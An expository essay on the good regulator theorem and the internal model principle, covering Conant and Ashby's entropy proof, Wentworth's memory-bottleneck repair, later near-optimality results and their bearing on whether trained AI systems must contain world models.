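# The internal model principle versus the good regulator theorem

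## Regulation, models and the question about AI systems

Regulation means keeping some outcome within bounds while outside influences push against it. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C regulates, and so does the part of a cow's brain that keeps the animal's blood at a steady temperature. Two theorems of the 1970s connect regulation to modelling. The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated and proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. The internal model principle comes from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design systems such as autopilots and motor drives. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved it for one large class of systems.

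The internal model principle and the good regulator theorem start from different assumptions and use "model" in different senses, but writers on brains and artificial intelligence cite both as proof that a system that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them. If that were true in a strong enough sense, capable AI systems would contain such models too, even though nobody writes their inner workings by hand.

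### The parts of a control problem

In the heated room, the thermostat is the regulator, or controller (the words are synonyms here), and the room with its heater is the plant, the thing under control. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 19 and 25 °C figures, calls the acceptable states the good set and stresses that an observer imposes it. Nothing in the physics of a thermostat makes 18 °C a failure.

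A cold night is a disturbance, an outside influence that drives the room away from the good set. Control theorists usually also describe the process that generates the disturbances, which they call the exosystem. The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle* give an example with three variables. The first, w₁, never changes and represents a constant disturbance. The other two follow the equations dw₂/dt = ωw₃ and dw₃/dt = −ωw₂, so w₂ is a sine wave of frequency ω. In the notes, w₂ is a reference signal, a moving target that the plant has to follow, and the tracking error is the difference between the two. The equations fix the wave's frequency but not its height or starting point, so an exosystem describes a family of signals. For a house, an exosystem could describe an outdoor temperature with a constant average and a 24-hour cycle, without specifying how cold the week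 will be.

The exosystem is autonomous, meaning it evolves according to its own state alone and the regulator cannot affect it. It need not be a real device. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that Wonham called it a "convenient fiction", a stand-in for whatever disturbances the designer wants the controller to withstand.

Information can reach a regulator by two routes. An ordinary thermostat measures the room and reacts once the temperature has drifted. This is feedback, and engineers call it error feedback when the regulator responds to the gap between the actual and the desired outcome. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could turn up the heat as the night grows cold, before the room cools. This is feedforward. Conant and Ashby called the two kinds of regulation "error-controlled" and "cause-controlled", and described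 both in the cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the animal, however, a recorder in the brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

Most definitions of "model" in this literature rest on a map between systems that preserves their dynamics. For example, a map from a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour clock can send each hour to the one that shows the same time, so 15 goes to 3. Advancing the first clock by an hour and then applying the map (15, 16, 4) gives the same result as applying the map and then advancing the second clock (15, 3, 4). In symbols, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f and g advance the first and second clocks and h is the map. A map with this property is a homomorphism. This one loses information, since 3 on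 the 12-hour clock may mean the morning or the afternoon. A homomorphism that loses no information, such as the map between two 12-hour clocks with different numerals, is an isomorphism.

### The two results

The good regulator theorem concerns regulators that make the outcome vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the actions of the simplest such regulator are a fixed function of the regulated system's states, so they called this regulator a model of the system.

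Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. The principle concerns regulation that is exact, meaning that the error goes to zero and stays there, and structurally stable, meaning that it remains exact after small changes in the system's parameters. Such regulation requires error feedback and a copy of the exosystem's dynamics inside the feedback loop.

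*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) then extended the principle to abstract automata, which have states and transition rules but need not be linear.

The two results involve models of different things. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator models the system it regulates, which in their airport example means the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. In Francis and Wonham's principle, the regulator models whatever generates the disturbances and reference signals, and it does not need a copy of the plant. Here, "environment" means everything outside the regulator, so that the word covers both.

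### Does one result descend from the other?

Popular accounts often present the internal model principle as an explicit formulation of the good regulator theorem, and some specialists come close to this view. Virgo and colleagues write that control theory took up Conant and Ashby's idea under a new name. In the paper with Baltieri as first author, the same four researchers say more cautiously that the principle "in some sense formalises" the older claim.

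Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gave the idea different origins, beginning with Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described the nervous system as a calculating machine able to model external events. For the engineering, he went back to the feedback theory that Bell Telephone Laboratories researchers had worked out by the 1930s. Error feedback alone could shrink the tracking error, but only with high loop gain, which makes the system react violently to small errors. Adding a model of the reference signal's generator brought the error to exactly zero at moderate gain.

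Integral control is a familiar example. One component of the controller adds up the error over time, so its output stops changing only when the error is zero, and it can then hold a constant correction for as long as necessary. That component is a model of an exosystem whose output never changes. The next forerunner Wonham names is Otto Smith, whose predictive control scheme, described in a 1958 book, contained an internal model. The note's seven references include nothing by Conant or Ashby.

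Francis and Wonham's 1975 paper cites neither Conant nor Ashby. Five of its six references deal with linear control and matrix theory, and the other is C. R. Kelley's 1968 book on manual and automatic control. But in 1974 Wonham's group in Toronto had cited Conant's 1969 article on the information transfer that regulation requires. Conant and Ashby credited that article with suggesting that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation.

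The engineers cited Conant's earlier article, so they knew at least the forerunner of the good regulator theorem. But the citation does not make the internal model principle a formulation of that theorem, because the good regulator theorem is about the least possible scatter of outcomes and the internal model principle is about errors that go to zero and stay there under perturbation. The engineers and Conant and Ashby did start from the same older conjecture, that the brain works by building models of its environment. Conant and Ashby described this suggestion as common and attributed it to no one.

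### Five senses of "contains a model"

Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and everything else. Their examples ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, to a subway map on which only the connections are right. They conceded that one could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definitions. "The system contains a model of its environment" can express at least five claims. The following list orders them from weakest to strongest, using a house's heating controller as the example.

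1. *Correlation.* The regulator's states vary with those of the environment. The heater is on more often on cold nights, so someone who sees only the switch can guess the weather better than chance.
2. *Mapping.* Each state of the environment goes with one definite state of the regulator. A controller that looks up the outdoor temperature in a table and sets the heater accordingly meets this condition.
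3. *Copied dynamics.* The regulator has internal states that follow one another as the environment's states do. A controller with a built-in daily cycle of expected outdoor temperatures has such states, and they go on changing in the right order with every sensor unplugged.
4. *A model in use.* Signals from the environment correct the copy, and the regulator's actions depend on it. The controller compares its expected temperature with the sensor outside, shifts the expectation, and starts heating an hour before the cold arrives.
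5. *A separable model.* The copy is a distinct part, which an investigator could find and read. An engineer could open the controller's program and print out its forecast for tomorrow.

These are distinct. The lookup table has no dynamics of its own, so its output stops changing if the outdoor sensor's reading does. A controller can run a daily cycle that has no connection to its heater. And a regulator could depend on a model that is spread across all its parts, with no single part identifiable as the forecast.

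A mapping is a stronger claim than a correlation only where different environments lead to different states of the regulator. A heater jammed in the "on" position satisfies the mapping condition, because every outdoor temperature goes with the same setting, but that setting correlates with nothing. The copied-dynamics condition can also be met trivially. Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a map from one system onto another, usually simpler, that preserves the dynamics, and they point out that this definition admits trivial instances. For example, if a clock and the fish tank next to it are treated as a single system, the clock alone is a model of that system, although it carries no information about the fish.

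Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between being a model and having one. As Virgo and colleagues use the terms, a system is a model of something if it behaves like a coarse-grained version of that thing, and has a model of something if its states encode expectations about that thing. Mapping and copied dynamics concern being a model, while having a model is closer to a model in use, although for Virgo and colleagues an outside observer supplies the expectations.

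### Selection theorems and the agent-like structure problem

A selection theorem lets us infer something about a system's internal structure from the behaviour it was selected for. The selection process may be natural selection, an engineer discarding designs that fail, or the training of a neural network, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs score well. The score usually depends only on outputs, so developers end up with a system that performs well but whose internal organisation they did not choose and cannot easily determine. If a theorem showed that any system performing this well must have a particular structure, developers would learn something about that organisation without having to inspect the system.

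People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, would particularly like such a theorem to conclude that the system contains a world model. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. If a capable system always kept its world model in a separable part, investigators could in principle read off its predictions, even for untested situations, and compare them with its statements to users. They would also know that the model existed before spending years looking for it.

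The alignment researcher John Wentworth has set out an ambitious version of this hope as the agent-like structure problem. The task is to prove or refute the conjecture that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process (a part that takes in a problem and returns a plan). The conjectured probability approaches one as the system grows in size or optimising power.

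The word "robustly" excludes cases such as a computer loaded with a ready-made attack on a security hole. It could seize machines all over the world without a model of any of them, but it would stop succeeding once somebody patched the hole. Francis and Wonham's requirement that regulation keep working when parameters change is a similar but much narrower condition. The Alignment Forum post *The Internal Model Principle* grew out of the question, asked with this problem in mind, of whether Wonham's abstract version can count as a selection theorem.

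Wentworth's standard is at the top of the list of five. He wants the world model to be a subsystem that interacts with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. Proving that a system behaves as if it had a model does not meet the standard, and he cites the good regulator theorem as a result that fails for this reason. A qualifying theorem must also assume an environment rich enough to resemble the everyday world, which rules out any proof that assumes an environment without hidden state. Wentworth had proposed a repair of the good regulator theorem in 2021, and *Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, connects that repair with his later programme to find more results of the same type.

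The conjecture as it stands faces a serious objection. For any agent that first works out the state of the world and then plans, it seems possible to construct another that improves its guesses and plans together in one loop and reaches the same final plan. This second agent's memory would contain no finished world model. If the construction works, good performance alone does not guarantee that an agent's world model is separate from its planning. The second agent generally needs more computation, so a theorem might still hold for efficient systems, but it would have to assume efficiency. The good regulator theorem already makes an assumption of this sort, since it covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

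## Conant and Ashby: the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system

The good regulator theorem has a short proof that relies on one property of entropy, a measure of how spread out outcomes are. Critics of the theorem mostly object to what Conant and Ashby took it to mean, and their objections are easier to judge after seeing the proof.

### The setup and the measure of success

Conant and Ashby divided a system into the regulator and everything else. The set R contains the regulator's possible actions, and the set S contains the events that can occur in the rest of the system. An action r and an event s together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s) in a third set, Z. Each event s has a fixed probability p(s). The regulator may act at random, so choosing a regulator means choosing a table of conditional probabilities p(r|s), which gives the chance of each action r for each event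 s.

At first they called a regulator good if it always keeps the outcome inside a set of acceptable events. Their example was a hunter firing at a pheasant, who regulates well if the shot hits the bird whatever its angle, the wind and the light. For the theorem they switched to a different criterion, the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit, and two outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10% have about 0.47 bits. A regulator is optimal if no other table p(r|s) gives a lower H(Z). Conant and Ashby preferred entropy because it needs no numerical scale, so it works even when an observer can only sort the outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

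### The proof

The main step is the lemma that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes different actions in the same state, those actions must lead to the same outcome.

Suppose this were false. Then in some state s the regulator would sometimes take action r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂ across all states, labelled so that a is at least as large as b. Now adjust the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often. A small probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁, and every other outcome keeps its probability. Only two terms of the entropy change, and they become

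−(a + Δ) log(a + Δ) − (b − Δ) log(b − Δ).

The derivative of this expression with respect to Δ is log[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)]. The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The adjusted regulator does better than the original, so the original was not optimal.

The theorem follows from the lemma. In a given state, any optimal regulator may still choose among several actions, but by the lemma they all produce the same outcome. Keeping one action for each state and discarding the rest leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged, so the regulator is still optimal. Its behaviour is now a function h from S to R, with r = h(s). Conant and Ashby called this the simplest optimal regulator. "Simplest" has a narrow meaning here, since the proof removes only randomness.

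They also assumed that every optimal regulator produces the same distribution of outcomes, and remarked that dropping this assumption would only complicate the proof. But they didn't need it, because they never compared two optimal regulators in the proof.

### Examples with two states and three actions

Let S be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the regulator choose R from 0, 1 and 2, and let the outcome Z be the remainder when S + R is divided by 2. If the regulator always chooses 0, Z equals S and has an entropy of 1 bit. If the regulator copies the system, so that R = S, the sum is either 0 or 2. Z is then always 0, and its entropy is 0, the lowest possible.

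A regulator that plays 1 when S is 1 but tosses a coin between 0 and 2 when S is 0 is also optimal, because both 0 and 2 leave a remainder of 0. It is not a function of S, because it can take either of two actions when S is 0. It does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators and this one is not among them.

There are nine functions from the two states to the three actions. Four of them are optimal, two by holding Z at 0 and two by holding it at 1. The other five leave Z with a full bit of entropy. One of these five takes action 2 when S is 0 and action 0 when S is 1, so its actions reveal the state perfectly without regulating Z at all. All nine regulators are functions of S, so being a function of the system doesn't make a regulator good, even though some optimal regulator always has this property.

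The conclusion is even weaker when the outcome depends only on the regulator. Let Z be the remainder when R is divided by 2, so that S has no effect. A regulator that always plays 0 is then optimal. It satisfies the theorem, since h(0) = h(1) = 0 is a function, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the system. Yet it has only one state, so observing it reveals nothing about S. Another regulator, which plays 0 when S is 0 and 2 when S is 1, reveals S completely but is only equally successful and, by their standard, equally simple.

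The theorem has more content when the task forces different responses. If no single action gives the best outcome in two different states, h has to send those states to different actions. For example, if the regulator in the first example, where Z depends on S + R, no longer has action 2, only R = S and R = 1 − S are optimal, and an observer can infer the state from the action under either one. But this information about the system comes from ψ, the function that fixes the outcomes, and the theorem places no condition on ψ that would guarantee it.

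### What the authors claimed for it

Conant and Ashby were writing for people who modelled complicated things, such as the air traffic around New York or the hormones of a pregnant sheep, in the hope that a model might help. They thought the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". The designer of an airport regulator could start by building a model without worrying that a colleague would later call the work useless. They added that, in the wide class of cases the theorem covers, successful regulation implies that a sufficiently similar model of the system exists. Someone might have built it on purpose, or it might have developed as the regulator improved. The second possibility would apply to trained AI systems.

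Conant and Ashby's larger ambition was a "theoretical neurology". They complained that students of the brain had long assumed that whatever the brain does must be right, since it is the organ of thinking. People had once taken the same view of the heart as a pump, but hydraulic engineers now know what a pump ought to do and can measure how efficiently the heart does it. Conant and Ashby wanted the theory of regulation to supply a similar standard for the brain. They thought the theorem had already established that the brain "must" model its environment.

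Conant and Ashby qualified these claims. Their abstract applies the conclusion to the brain only insofar as it is successful and efficient as a regulator for survival. In their first comment on the theorem, they conceded that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate, but added that all of these are unnecessarily complex. The coin-tossing regulator in the example is one. Their comment therefore corrects the paper's title, which is false as written because it says "every".

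For the brain, though, the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The theorem covers only exactly optimal regulators, and the paper has no version for nearly optimal ones. If an animal responds wrongly at random one time in a hundred, its responses are not a function of its surroundings, so the theorem does not apply to it. The abstract also describes the brain as forming models "in learning", but the proof compares finished regulators and does not cover how one changes with experience. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits the 1970 paper with inspiring many people, but says that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings and that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks.

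### Is a function of the system a model of it?

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby wrote that a regulator as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. An isomorphism is always invertible, but the function h in the theorem need not be, as the regulator that always plays 0 shows.

The word came from their survey of possible definitions. One of these covers machines with internal states and amounts to the earlier clock example with inputs added. A theorem that established it would say something about dynamics. Another definition treats machines as black boxes. It ignores internal states and compares only what goes in with what comes out. Conant and Ashby used essentially this one. If a shared input i leads to the event σ(i) in the system and ρ(i) in the regulator, their condition is that some function h satisfies

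ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

They called this a type of isomorphism. But a regulator that always does the same thing meets the condition for any system. Their third comment on the theorem is more careful and makes a weaker claim than the abstract. They wrote that when the regulator and the system share an input, the regulator must be a "homo- or isomorphism" of the system, but when the regulator gets its information through the system, its actions are only mapped versions of the system's events. Even "homomorphism" suggests more structure than the black-box condition requires.

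The stronger wording is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious, but it objects only to the step from models to consciousness. It grants "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. They claimed in their title that the regulator *is* a model, not that it *contains* one, and their proof describes nothing inside the regulator.

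Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a work of mathematics. On his reading, an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses an action on that basis. Equivalent here means that the two give the same response to every input, even if only one of them reconstructs the state. Wentworth's example is a regulator that returns whatever it receives, which a wire from the sensor to the output could do when R = S is optimal. He found it "rather silly" to call this a model of a system that might be very complex.

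Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, call a rule that assigns actions to states a policy. They usually reserve "model" for something that predicts what would happen after each possible action. The function h is a policy, because it gives the action to take in state s but no way to work out what would have followed from a different action. A learning program with no predictive component, which these researchers would call model-free, can therefore still be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense.

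The paper's comments do not resolve this objection, because the black-box definition omits internal states. Conant and Ashby did remark earlier that their variables could depend on the past, so their account also covers regulators with memory. An element of S might then be a whole week of weather, and by the theorem the heater's setting would be a function of that week. But the regulator still would not need internal states that follow one another as the weather does. Of the five senses in the previous section, the theorem establishes only the mapping.

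### Low entropy is not a goal

A regulator that minimises entropy makes the outcome predictable, but not necessarily good. By this measure, a hunter who never loads the gun does as well as one who never misses, because each always gets the same result.

One commenter under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* made the point with streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcome varies. If it does nothing, the streets are always filthy and the entropy is minimal. A small version of the example fits the 1970 setup exactly. Suppose half of all days are calm and half are windy. Sweeping keeps the streets clean on calm days, but on windy days they end up littered regardless. Sweeping every day therefore leaves 1 bit of entropy. The entropy is zero if the regulator never sweeps or sweeps only on windy days, when sweeping has no effect,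 so both of these policies are optimal.

Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby said so. They did define successful regulation as minimal entropy, H(Z), and acknowledged that this can give different results from another common measure of success, the root-mean-square size of the outcomes. Given this definition, the objection doesn't apply to the theorem, but it still applies to the title, because readers who see "good regulator" will think of thermostats that keep rooms comfortable.

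Wentworth was less troubled by the choice of entropy, because he thought one could translate other goals into it. His construction gives each outcome a utility, a number measuring how desirable it is, and shifts the scale so that all the utilities are negative. It then attaches more random coin tosses to worse outcomes, so that an outcome with utility −3 brings three bits of extra randomness. Minimising the total entropy then favours better outcomes. A later commenter pointed out that the translation needs a correction that depends on each outcome's probability. Wentworth also agreed that the 1970 proof does not work with his construction. In that proof R and S completely determine the outcome, which leaves no room for extra coin tosses.

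A successful regulator can also be a function of S when the goal is something other than low entropy. Suppose that the regulator can see the state and aims to land in a set of acceptable outcomes. If each state has at least one action that achieves this, picking one such action per state gives a successful regulator that is a function of S. Picking the action with the highest utility in each state works in the same way. The entropy objection therefore barely weakens the theorem itself. But the mapping is a weak requirement, since any regulator that sees the state and gains nothing by randomising can use one action per state.

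### What the regulator can see

The mathematician John Baez got stuck reading the paper. In a passage quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, he complained of nonstandard notation and unclearly stated hypotheses, and he formulated his own guess at the theorem's core. One important unstated hypothesis is that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system, which Conant and Ashby assumed by letting the regulator be any table p(r|s). Wentworth objected that they had first described a regulator that acts on some input and then, without saying so, replaced it with one that has perfect information.

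The theorem fails without this assumption. In the example where Z is the remainder of S + R, the regulator might read S through a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. It can do no better than to play whatever the sensor shows. Z is then 0 nine times in ten, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits. When S is 0, this regulator usually plays 0 but sometimes plays 1, and the two actions have different outcomes, so the lemma is false for it and its actions are not a function of S. The proof fails because it requires a regulator that can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in the others, which is impossible for a regulator that cannot reliably tell the states apart.

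In their third comment, Conant and Ashby noted that their proof does not refer to the regulator's inputs. They presented this as a strength, since the theorem would then apply however the regulator gets its information. That is correct whenever the regulator receives the full state, but they did not mention that it may receive less.

Their last comment deals with a different assumption, that the probabilities p(s) stay fixed. If the probabilities drift slowly, they wrote, the theorem holds over any period in which they are nearly constant, and the mapping h changes along with them. This answer is sound. Entropy is peculiar in that the best action in one state can depend on how common the other states are. Suppose the first of three states always leads to outcome A, the second always leads to outcome B, and the third lets the regulator choose between A and B. If their probabilities are 50%,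 30% and 20%, choosing A gives a 70–30 split and an entropy of 0.88 bits, while choosing B gives an even split and an entropy of 1 bit, so A is better. If the first two probabilities are swapped, B is better. The regulator's designer therefore has to know the probabilities of the states as well as the effects of each action.

The theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect information, but Wentworth showed that it still holds for a regulator that receives only sensor readings, as long as those readings determine the state exactly. For regulators with less information, he changed the goal from low entropy to high expected utility, then added a memory limit to reach a conclusion about what the regulator stores.

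## Wentworth: limited memory can force a regulator to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth first switches to expected utility and allows for imperfect observations. These two changes lead only to a result about the regulator's behaviour. To reach a conclusion about its internals, he also requires the regulator to store its observations before it learns which task it will face.

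### Acting on imperfect observations

Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Unlike entropy, it is a sum with a separate term for each observation, so a regulator can maximise it one observation at a time.

Wentworth's regulator receives an observation X instead of the state S itself. What an observation x reveals about the system is the posterior distribution P(S|x), the probability of each state given that observation. Write u(r, s) for the expected utility of action r in state s. The best action after observing x is the one that maximises

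Σ P(s|x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over all states. The observation enters this formula only through the posterior, so if two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best after both. When several actions tie, a regulator could still respond differently to the two observations. Wentworth counted this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby had counted coin-tossing. The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the posterior.

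This covers the case of the faulty sensor, where the 1970 theorem fails. When the sensor reads 0, the posterior is 90% for state 0 and 10% for state 1. The regulator's action is a function of that posterior, but not of the state itself.

Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, since its choice after one observation can affect the best choice after another. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it does, even when the state and the action together leave the outcome partly to chance. Suppose that after observing x₀ the regulator takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise. Let Q_a be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took a after x₀ and changed nothing else, and define Q_b in the same way for b. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two:

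P(Z) = q Q_a(Z) + (1 − q) Q_b(Z).

Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts, and more if the parts differ. So unless Q_a and Q_b are identical, the regulator would do better to always choose the same one of the two actions. Suppose the faulty sensor gives both readings equally often, and the regulator always copies a reading of 1. The outcome has 0.47 bits of entropy if the regulator also copies a reading of 0, and 1 bit if it plays 1 instead. Tossing a coin between these policies gives 0.88 bits, which is more than their average of 0.73.

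Wentworth's worry does not affect this proof, because Q_a and Q_b already include whatever happens after all the other observations. The same reasoning applies to two observations with the same posterior. Responding to them differently mixes two outcome distributions, which either raises the entropy or makes no difference. Where it makes no difference, Harwood removed the variation as unnecessary.

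Harwood stressed that his theorem and Wentworth's result about posteriors are both behavioural, so a table that pairs each sensor reading with an action satisfies them without computing any probabilities. When a commenter asked for a practical example, Harwood called the setup a toy model and agreed it was little use for most control engineering. He cared about it because lowering entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal.

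### Storing an observation before the task arrives

In Wentworth's final version, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It first observes X and stores a summary of it, M. It then loses access to X and receives a second input, Y. Y determines how actions and states turn into outcomes, so Wentworth described it as choosing the game. The regulator must choose its action using only M and Y. Y carries no information about S, so any information the regulator can use about the system must come from M.

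The theorem, for variables with finitely many values, is as follows. Suppose that the regulator's action maximises expected utility for every observation and every task, and that M holds as little information as any memory that makes this possible. Suppose also that the tasks are rich enough: whenever two observations x and x′ lead to different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action after x than after x′. Then, for any two observations,

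M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

Each memory state corresponds to one posterior, and each posterior to one memory state.

To prove this, first suppose that M(x) = M(x′). On any given task, the regulator must then take the same action after both observations, because it has nothing else to tell them apart. If their posteriors differed, some task would require different actions after x and x′, and the regulator would get at least one of them wrong. An optimal regulator therefore never gives the same memory state to observations with different posteriors. If two observations have equal posteriors, the same action is best after both on every task, so a memory that kept them apart would hold information that never improves an action, and it would not be the smallest.

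Wentworth assumed a single optimal strategy to keep the proof short, and he wrote that the conclusion holds without this assumption. If several strategies tie for optimal, however, the richness condition must require that no single action is best after both observations. Otherwise the regulator could take that action in both cases and merge the two observations.

The variety of tasks makes the regulator keep the posterior, and the limit on memory makes it discard everything else. Without the limit, M could be a complete copy of X. An observer could calculate the posterior from that copy, as from any raw data, but few people would call a recording of the sky a model of the weather.

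### A greenhouse with two tasks

A greenhouse controller photographs the evening sky, stores a summary and deletes the photograph. Clear and cloudy skies are equally common. A clear sky means an 80% chance of frost that night and a cloudy sky a 40% chance. Later the owner sets one of two tasks, each equally often. In the heating task, the controller scores 1 if it turns the heater on and frost comes, or leaves it off and the night is mild, and otherwise it scores 0. In the covering task, covering the plants scores 0.9 in any weather, while leaving them bare scores 1 on a mild night and 0 in a frost. The expected scores are:

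| Task and action | After a clear sky | After a cloudy sky |
|---|---|---|
| Heating: on | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Heating: off | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Covering: cover | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Covering: leave bare | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A controller that remembers whether the sky was clear or cloudy turns the heater on after a clear sky and off after a cloudy one, averaging 0.7 on the heating task. It always covers the plants, which scores 0.9, so its overall average is 0.8. Without that memory, it must treat every night as having a 60% chance of frost. Its best heating policy is then to leave the heater on, which averages 0.6 and lowers its overall average to 0.75. The smallest optimal memory therefore has two states, one for each posterior.

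If the owner drops the heating task, only the covering task remains. Covering is best after either sky, so the merged memory scores 0.9, the same as the memory that separates the skies. The smallest optimal memory then has a single state and holds no information about the weather, even though frost still kills bare plants and the posteriors are as far apart as before. If the owner drops the covering task instead, the controller still has to separate the skies. The controller needs to separate them only when the difference between the posteriors changes the best decision in some task.

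Even the two tasks together would not force the owner's memory to distinguish a clear sky from a hazy one that means a 70% chance of frost. The best actions after both skies are to heat and to cover, so the smallest optimal memory merges them. To separate them, the owner would need a task whose best action changes between a 70% and an 80% chance of frost. A cover so expensive that using it scores only 0.25 would create such a task, because leaving the plants bare scores 0.2 on average after a clear sky and 0.3 after a hazy one. When the only states are frost and no frost, a task with two actions has at most one such switching point. Forcing the memory to track the chance of frost to the nearest percentage point, with 101 possible values, would take a hundred of these tasks.

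In the theorem, performance also takes strict priority over saving memory. If the extra memory state carried a penalty of more than 0.05 points a night, merging clear and cloudy skies would be the better design.

### Regulators that are only nearly optimal

Wentworth's theorem applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal, but two later papers show that part of it survives when performance is merely good. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studied agents that bet on future observations. He measured their regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that an agent misses. Suppose that an event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another, and that an agent's memory merges the two. On bets about that event, the agent's regret, averaged over the two histories, is then at least

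2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the heating task γ is 0.1, so the bound is one sixth. A controller that always turns the heater on has no regret after a clear sky. After a cloudy sky it scores 0.4 when it could have scored 0.6, a regret of one third. Its average regret is exactly one sixth, the lowest possible with a memory that merges the two skies, so any controller with a lower regret must distinguish them in its memory. Nayebi's bound doesn't assume a minimal memory, so it gives only half of Wentworth's conclusion. It shows that the memory contains at least these distinctions, but the memory may contain much more.

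In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps in one of several environments and have to work out which one from experience. Suppose two environments require different actions in a state that every near-optimal agent has a reasonable chance of reaching. Then the distribution of the agent's memory on reaching that state must differ between the environments. If the sets of good actions overlap, one shared action may work in both, so the memory doesn't have to separate them. This is also why the controller can merge the skies in the covering task. The agent must be closer to optimal for the result to hold when agents reach the state rarely or late, or when a wrong action there reduces performance only slightly.

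### Whether the results are new

*Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* treats Wentworth's theorem as an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem, which Wentworth cited. According to that theorem, the posterior is the smallest summary of X that preserves everything X reveals about S. Statisticians call such a summary a minimal sufficient statistic. In a reply under the post, a commenter who is evidently Wentworth (he refers to "my own version") fully agreed with this view of the 1970 theorem and agreed "at least somewhat" about his own.

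Others have also been unimpressed by the original theorem. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) argues that the theorem's regulator problem is equivalent to ordinary decision theory. Harwood agreed in the comments on his explainer, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), that the 1970 result "has nothing to do with modelling and is not very interesting".

The objection is largely right about the mathematics. Once a regulator has to keep everything it has learned about S, standard statistics shows that the smallest memory is equivalent to the posterior. But the minimal map theorem doesn't specify when a regulator has to keep everything, and with only the covering task it has to keep nothing. *Some remarks* makes a similar point when it argues that, for a fixed utility function, a regulator needs to predict only the utility that its policy will bring,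 which is why learning programs can succeed without a model of the environment. Wentworth adds the condition that later tasks must make every difference between posteriors matter to some decision. The theorem's conclusion that the memory must preserve every difference depends largely on this condition. Whether a real environment meets it is an empirical question that the proof can't answer.

Nayebi also disputes that this kind of result was already known. He points out that the classical theory of control under uncertainty showed that an optimal controller *can* act on its probabilities for the hidden states, but not that a successful controller *must* contain anything like them.

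### The format and the dynamics remain open

Wentworth assumed that the regulator has a separate memory, M, and that everything the regulator learns from X has to pass through M. He did not try to show that a successful regulator would develop such a bottleneck. A regulator that keeps the photograph until the task arrives can do just as well with a table listing an action for every combination of photograph and task.

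Given the bottleneck, the theorem determines which observations the memory distinguishes, but the designer can choose how to encode them, as Wentworth acknowledged. The greenhouse controller can store 1 for a clear sky and 0 for a cloudy one, or the reverse. Its memory does not contain the 80% figure. If clear skies meant a 90% chance of frost, the same memory and actions would still be optimal. An investigator who knew both tasks and watched the controller perform them could infer that frost is more likely than not after a clear sky, and that its probability after a cloudy sky is between 10% and 50%, but nothing more precise. Nayebi proved more generally that optimal answers to even-odds bets need not determine an agent's probabilities, although bets at many different odds can reveal them. He also showed that two agents with the smallest memories for the same bets must draw the same distinctions,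 but may encode them differently.

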